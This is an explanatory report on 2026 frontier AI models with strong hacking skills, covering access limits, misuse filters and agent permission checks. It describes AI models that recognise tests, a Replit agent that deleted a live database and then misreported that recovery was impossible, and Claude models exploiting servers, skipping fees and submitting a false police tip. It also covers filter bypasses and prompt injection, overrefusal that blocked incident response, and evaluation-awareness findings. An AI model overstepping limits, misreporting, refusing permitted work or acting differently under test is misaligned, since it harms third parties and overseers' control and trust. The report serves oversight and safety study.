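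A model may also look safer than it is if it can recognise tests. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argues that a more capable model would be better at predicting what examiners want, whatever its real preferences. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that Anthropic had trained away warning signs without understanding their cause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he partly disagreed about the substance, and that the system card had been fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for superintelligence.

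Practical alignment does not depend on what the model prefers, but Yudkowsky's objection still bears on whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt that it will. Before letting staff use the first version as an agent, the company spent 24 hours testing for misalignment and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The worst behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, partly because the tests could not reproduce very long sessions on networked computers. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should rely more on staged release and live monitoring than on tests beforehand. That seems right for rare failures, which may not appear until a model has done a lot of real work.

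The argument gets stronger if the failure rate stops falling while skill keeps growing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, although it was better at hacking.

### Whom limited access stops

Limiting access works best against misuse by outsiders. The espionage group of 2025 could use Claude because it could get accounts and tell a plausible story. To use Mythos Preview, it would have had to pass as a major software company, break into one, or find an insider to help. A state could do any of these, but they are much harder than writing a better prompt.

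Vetted users face fewer barriers than an ordinary customer might. Anthropic ran classifiers to detect prohibited or risky hacking work, but for Glasswing partners it used them only for monitoring, because blocking would have interfered with legitimate security work. The model could still refuse requests, and in Anthropic's tests attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as they had with Opus 4.6. Beyond those refusals, little would have stopped a dishonest employee at a partner until somebody acted on an alert.

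Vetting organisations does not stop the model from taking unsanctioned actions. Limiting access may increase the damage from each such action, because the selected organisations run the most important systems. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. The programme's expected uses included penetration testing.

Anthropic recognised this danger and urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The advice is sensible, but it leaves containment and supervision to the partners.

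### The users who got in anyway

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got around the restriction on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

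The group that gained access to Mythos seems to have needed no great hacking skill. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that its members reportedly guessed where the model was located. According to Tom's Hardware, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used existing access to get in, then let others in. The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, none of them related to hacking.

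No harm came to light, but this was due more to the group's intentions than to the restriction. The harmless requests may also have helped the group go unnoticed, since Anthropic's misuse classifiers are meant to detect hacking work and would have been unlikely to flag people building websites. A spy with the same access would have been more likely to trigger an alert, though perhaps only after getting something useful.

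The group used a copy of the model that ran on somebody else's computers, and the model itself did not leak. An operator can cut off that kind of access once it knows about it, but nobody can cut off a thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

The programme has to grow if it is to protect more than a small part of the world's software, but each new partner brings more staff and contractors who might let someone in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic did require its new partners to meet security standards before they got access.

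### How long the restriction could last

Rival models were close behind Mythos Preview from the start. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview had in its first test. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. The newer version had also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend.

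Test results differ on how fully OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview, but either way the lead was a matter of months. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside testing suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for security work, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than the standard GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

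In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no one else who had. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added filters. The public had waited about nine weeks for a model of this class from Anthropic.

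Those weeks helped only to the extent that defenders fixed the flaws they found. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and fixing them. Until a flaw is fixed, an attacker who finds it independently can still exploit it. Once a fix is ready, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it, and most of them were never part of Glasswing.

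## Claude Fable 5, its filters, and exceptions for verified defenders

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both products use the same model weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has extra filters that pass requests on certain dangerous topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public would get Mythos-class skill at writing software and analysing documents, but only Opus-class skill at hacking.

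In Anthropic's tests without filters, Mythos 5 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

### What happens to a request

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the cyber classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results, its memory of past conversations and material from connected services. A harmless question can therefore trigger a block if an attached file contains attack code.

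The check has two stages. A probe first screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model that Anthropic trained on examples of prohibited hacking work. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks because those make large-scale abuse possible.

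In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request, and the user sees a notice about the switch. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same block, because the original request is still in the conversation. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets no substitute answer unless its developer has set up a fallback. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too. A block can also come partway through an answer.

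### What the filters block

Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. One, prohibited use, covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. Another, high-risk dual use, includes penetration testing and building exploits. Professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

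Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. The benign category includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs, investigating break-ins and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers are supposed to allow all of this, but they sometimes block it.

Some of the mistaken blocks are deliberate, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

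Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that widely available models would miss, but sees little point in withholding help that an attacker could get elsewhere. A search that is blocked now could therefore be allowed later, as rival models improve. Anthropic blocks the automatic building of exploits more strictly than the search for flaws.

### Attacks that got through

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of the 300 allowed turns, so some work usually got through first. Nobody in this test was trying to fool the classifiers.

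For a harder test, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It could split a hacking task into small pieces and rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses. The Opus 4.8 figure also matters because that model answers the requests Fable 5 will not, so an attacker who is blocked loses the newer model's skill but can still try to get help from the older one.

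Human testers also had trouble. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same filters, and succeeded on two of the simpler tasks. Contestants could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, or run highly automated attacks, so a real attacker would have an easier time. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting one method to the final filters, then used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

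AISI's testers made faster progress, getting answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it through a whole long task. These were interim results from a short test, and AISI was still working on its method when Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. A state can easily sustain an attack for that long, so the protection also depends on Anthropic noticing the attempts. The company keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

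A much smaller bypass led to Fable 5's withdrawal three days after its release. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

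Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave users very little they could not get from other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it.

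Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for bypasses. A bypass scores higher the further it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. That bypass would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

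### Wrongly blocked work and later changes

In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks and covers biology and other topics as well as hacking, so it is not an error rate. Most of the blocks could be mistakes. For example, if 5% of sessions triggered a filter, one session in 1,000 was a real attack, and the filters caught every attack, 98% of the flagged sessions would be harmless.

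An average over all users also hides the effect on security professionals, whose ordinary work is full of what the classifiers are meant to detect. Anthropic now tells them that Fable models can help with routine security tasks but that they should expect frequent switches to Opus.

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have the same kind of checks. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5, but offensive hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has put cyber classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 too, and requests flagged there may also go to Opus 4.8.

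Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its hacking filter raises more false alarms than some of its other filters. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, but only in the categories where false alarms were rarest as of September 2026, and hacking is not among them.

### A demonstration that both sides want

Suppose a security team hears that a component on its web server has a flaw. The report may be wrong, or the flaw may not affect the team's setup. The surest way to find out is to write a short program that exploits the flaw and see whether it works. After installing the fix, the team can run the program again to check that it fails. An attacker who has read the same report wants the same program, to use against anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix.

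OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user names a published flaw and asks for a working demonstration. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether the installed version is affected. For verified defenders, it writes the demonstration. When the user then asks to try the attack on a live server, GPT-5.5 declines even for a verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, builds a tool to do it.

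Since neither request shows whether the user has permission to attack anything, OpenAI relies on what it knows about the account instead.

### How the two verification schemes compare

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier and a Red tier. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since 6 October 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
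| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Defensive work, such as malware analysis and confirming flaws | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Offensive work, such as penetration testing and building exploits | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations only |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval on top of Red |
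| Still banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent | Hacking with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given |

The schemes differ most in how they treat individuals. Every Anthropic tier includes recent Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen selected organisations. By October, an independent researcher with a paid account and a government ID could apply to use Mythos Preview's successors for defensive work. OpenAI is more cautious with its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue.

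Higher tiers require more proof. An in-house team that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access must show that its organisation has a real security programme, that the testers are qualified, and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organisation must also carry out background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

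OpenAI keeps its normal safeguards on until an administrator and, in some products, the user switch to the reduced ones. A verified tester can therefore do everyday work under the normal safeguards and reduce them only for a job that requires it. Neither company lets customers simply resell this access, although Anthropic accepts applications from firms that want to use Claude in security services for clients.

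Anthropic also offers some of the model's skill without direct access. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risks come from users who can steer the model themselves. The product suits routine scanning, but a team responding to a break-in will probably have questions that no ready-made product is designed to answer.

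### What refusals cost defenders

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's models during a test. Its investigators wanted to use an AI model to analyse the attacker's actions, which numbered more than 17,000, according to SC Media. That meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

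The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the team's own computers. The analysis, which would usually take days, was finished in hours. The refusals delayed the investigation but did not prevent it.

Fortune (2026) reported that the first model came from a leading US company but did not name it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. If that is right, the filters stopped log analysis and incident response, both of which Anthropic classes as benign. A classifier that reads every file can easily misclassify a record of an attack as an attempted attack.

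David Bianco of Cisco Talos argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that a refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand when time matters most. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business, but most companies could not. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep ready a model that will not refuse.

Bianco adds that attackers face no such penalty, which slightly overstates the case. Attackers who use closed models do meet refusals, even if they get past most of them, and those who switch to open-weight models get hacking skill that is several months behind. But he is right that the penalty is heavier for defenders, because a defender with an intruder in the network can't wait a day and try again the way an attacker can.

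Anthropic has largely accepted the complaint that its filters wrongly block requests. At launch, it acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal and said it preferred releasing Fable 5 with broad filters to delaying it further. It has since begun using signs of an account's trustworthiness in the filters on its Opus models. OpenAI likewise presents Daybreak as a way to spare defenders needless refusals.

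Verification would help a team like Hugging Face's only if the team had it before the break-in. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is slow in an emergency. Approved users may still have some legitimate requests blocked. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware. This would be worth doing even if commercial models never refused, because it also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the company.

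### Whether training against misuse turns models against their users

Simeon Campos has pushed for protections against misuse, but he now thinks they may do something worse than waste defenders' time, as he argues in a November post, *Further Meditations* (simeon_c, 2026). He reports that an AI system effectively refused an order from his cofounder, known as Davidad.

The post gives few other details of what happened. Campos calls the system's behaviour misaligned and attributes it directly to safeguards against misuse, an explanation he reached two days after the event. He may be right, but he provides no logs and no comparison with a model that lacked the safeguards.

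Campos argues that people try to trick these models so constantly and skilfully that a model can keep refusing only if it has more resistance than any human has. He thinks training for this resistance makes the model paranoid about anything close to a forbidden subject, so it may treat a legitimate operator as an enemy. He also expects the model to become more likely to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

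Campos would remove most safeguards against hacking, including the filters, and work hard to help companies defend themselves. For biology, he would keep the filters but drop the trained refusals. He admits that unskilled attackers would gain from this, but he thinks that skilled ones already get past the safeguards and that defenders would gain more.

If training is the problem, a filter outside the model should do less harm than a trained refusal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic can add or remove most of the protection against hacking without retraining. Campos suspects, with less confidence, that filters also make an agent paranoid, because a block ends its run. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 on the same harmless tasks is one way to test this.

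The published evidence does not clearly favour Campos's explanation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, but it did so to finish the user's task, which is nearly the opposite of turning against the user. Campos points out that many recent incidents happened during hacking tests, but testers often run these with refusals weakened and filters off, and the tasks reward persistence. These conditions seem a simpler explanation.

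Campos proposes some useful experiments. In one, researchers would give a model a series of tasks, from ones close to hacking to ones that have nothing to do with it, and measure how often it acts against the user. He predicts that the rate would rise steeply as the tasks get close to hacking. Outside researchers could run this experiment. If the rise were much smaller in a version of the model without the trained refusals, his case would be a lot stronger.

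Another of his tests is weaker because it doesn't count the attacks that safeguards prevented. He would have OpenAI and Anthropic estimate what share of recent serious attacks used closed models, and would remove the safeguards built into the models if the share exceeded half. Closed models could account for most of the attacks that happened even if their safeguards had stopped many more.

The post has no replies on the forum LessWrong. For now, his argument is a good reason to run the experiments but not to remove the safeguards.

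### The users with the fewest safeguards

Verified access gives the fewest safeguards to the people doing the most dangerous work. This is unavoidable because penetration testers need a model that will run their tests, but it makes their accounts valuable to steal. In an email that a user reposted on bubbles.town, OpenAI warned verified customers that their access could make them "more attractive targets for threat actors". The activist who ran a hacking campaign on stolen API keys could have done more with a key from a verified tester.

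Both companies have therefore tightened the rules on signing in. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key. Anthropic requires teams with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on 15 December 2026.

Even when the account is secure and the tester is honest, the tester's agent could take unsanctioned actions with many of the hacking filters lifted. OpenAI makes the user responsible for staying within the approved scope, and Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that they have permission for each test. These commitments bind the tester but cannot stop the agent from running an unsanctioned command.

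## Permission checks on agents that can delete and change real systems

An agent can destroy an honest user's data without any hacking. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent several times that there was a code freeze, meaning it was to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database. By Lemkin's account on X, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

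The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. The agent also said it had panicked, but a model's account of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause. The set-up explains more, because the agent could change the live database while working on the app, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce the freeze.

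Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan but not change anything.

### Barriers and instructions

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, so it protected the data only as long as the agent obeyed. Replit's separation of databases protects the live data even if the agent misunderstands or ignores the user, because an agent that has no way to write to the live database can't delete it.

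Barriers often can't separate the deletions a job requires from harmful ones. A credential that lets an agent delete old customer records will often let it delete current ones too, but an agent that can't delete anything can't do the job. Coding tools therefore tend to combine a barrier around the agent with a permission check for actions that would cross it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this arrangement for Codex. On a user's computer, the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project, and network access is off by default. An approval policy then determines when the agent must stop and ask.

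The simplest permission check is a fixed rule. When OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company lets the agent reach expected web destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Under a fixed rule, the same request always gets the same result, no matter how the agent argues for it.

But users loosen permission checks that keep interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside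 OpenAI, who presumably understood the risk better than most.

### Approval by a person

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%.

Careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate, because most requests are harmless. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. A plan gives a reader more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that people read plans but approve commands without reading them.

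Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews requests instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

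The testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since the testers missed most of the commands even when they were fresh.

Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison, and the testers had little at stake because the projects weren't their own. Someone guarding their own company's database would probably take more care. Still, the gap is large, and even reviewers with three times the testers' catch rate would have caught fewer than half of the commands.

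Requiring both a person and a model to approve each command would have added little. The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans. It applies fixed rules first. Actions that only read files run without further review, and so do edits inside the user's project, because the user can inspect those edits in the project's version history. The user's own narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, which would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

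Another Claude model, acting as a classifier, checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Withholding the explanations means the agent cannot influence the decision by arguing that a deletion is safe. Withholding the files and web pages protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. However, the classifier sometimes lacks the information to determine whether the agent looked up the name of a target or made it up.

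The classifier checks whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to undo.

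After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to bypass the decision. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends the session instead.

The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is close to a barrier, but it works only if the classifier recognises what the command does.

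At Anthropic, auto mode once stopped Claude from ending processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting AI training in progress on hundreds of processors. The main advantage of having a second model check actions, instead of a person, is that no one had to be watching.

### How Codex's auto-review works

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a system in which a separate Codex agent decides, in the user's place, whether to approve an agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. Only the reviewer changes, and the agent keeps the same limits on files and network access. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the context, the security policy and the likely effect. It may approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested.

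Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review. Of the 720 that needed approval, the reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

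A denial includes reasons, as in auto mode, and repeated denials end the run. OpenAI also watches for the agent trying to game the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle, while a separate reviewer has no task to finish.

The reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox. That is reasonable if the sandbox contains only the user's own project files and those files are backed up. The reviewer would not have helped Lemkin if his live database had been inside the sandbox.

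### How often the second model is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what its staff wanted. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The classifier also needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40.

The quick first decision alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to cut needless blocks to about one-twentieth. That is a defensible choice for everyday programming, where people turn the checks off if they are interrupted too often. The stricter setting would make more sense for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

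Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. It also approved 99.1% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox, so it seems to have blocked about 1% needlessly. Its miss rate was lower than that of Anthropic's auto mode, but this does not show that auto-review is better, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones.

The choice of test cases can affect the results more than the choice of product. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on 128 ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's own analysis found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. This helps explain the high figure, because ambiguous requests test exactly that weakness. A user can reduce the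 risk by naming what the agent may delete, though people often give vague instructions because they don't yet know what needs deleting.

A blocked agent can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying dangerous actions until it reached the limit of three blocks in a row would succeed about 43% of the time. Most agents get dangerous actions through less often than this because they switch to something safe, but that means the protection depends partly on the agent's willingness to follow the instruction it received after the first block.

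Some evidence from real use favours auto mode over manual approval. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by another model.

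The checks have also improved through adversarial testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the missed attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

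The two products can be compared more directly on prompt injection. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, the company that had found a way past Fable 5's filters, to run 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Much of the difference comes from the models, since attacks on Anthropic's latest ones succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a permission check. Auto-review made a larger difference, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has released a new version of auto-review since the test.

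Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled auto-review into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Although people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one study, human approval is most useful when the system rarely asks for it. An engineer who stops to examine one planned change to a database can give it more attention than someone answering their sixtieth request of the afternoon.

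### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude did on other people's websites during tests and everyday work at the company. It covers four categories of cases: Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and got round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic informed the White House and each agency.

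Most of the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis and could not reach a tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a third case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

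Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, the company's explanation involves reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If training rewards a workaround, the model learns to use workarounds and may do so elsewhere.

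Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed over the summer. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't disclose the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed or a rate.

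Persistence explains the best-known case less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. The model left the name and contact details blank.

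Claude's instructions for this exercise barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the problem was more that Claude failed to notice a real police force would receive its tip than that it broke a rule. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this. A barrier that let the agent read pages but not send anything would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had thought of police forms in advance.

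The police found Claude's false tip about a murder case in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They were angrier about the delay in detecting and reporting it, which the department called "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. Anthropic's review of its records had started with hacking evaluations, which was a sensible way to find the worst incidents first, and only later moved on to other kinds of work. That probably explains part of the delay.

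Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, but concedes that training alone is not yet enough.

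Anthropic also built new tooling, which blocked every case in the report when the company tested it on them. This was a weak test, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A better test would use incidents the tool's builders had never seen, as Apollo Research did for auto mode. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

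Anthropic also believes that clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the cases. They probably would have, but the company acknowledges that real users write vague instructions every day. The university server case is different, because a model should not need to be told not to exploit a flaw in a stranger's computer to finish an analysis.

### Failing the task before breaking the rule

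Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It would require the company's models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a rule, Mythos Preview should have reported that it couldn't reach the university's tool and left the analysis unfinished.

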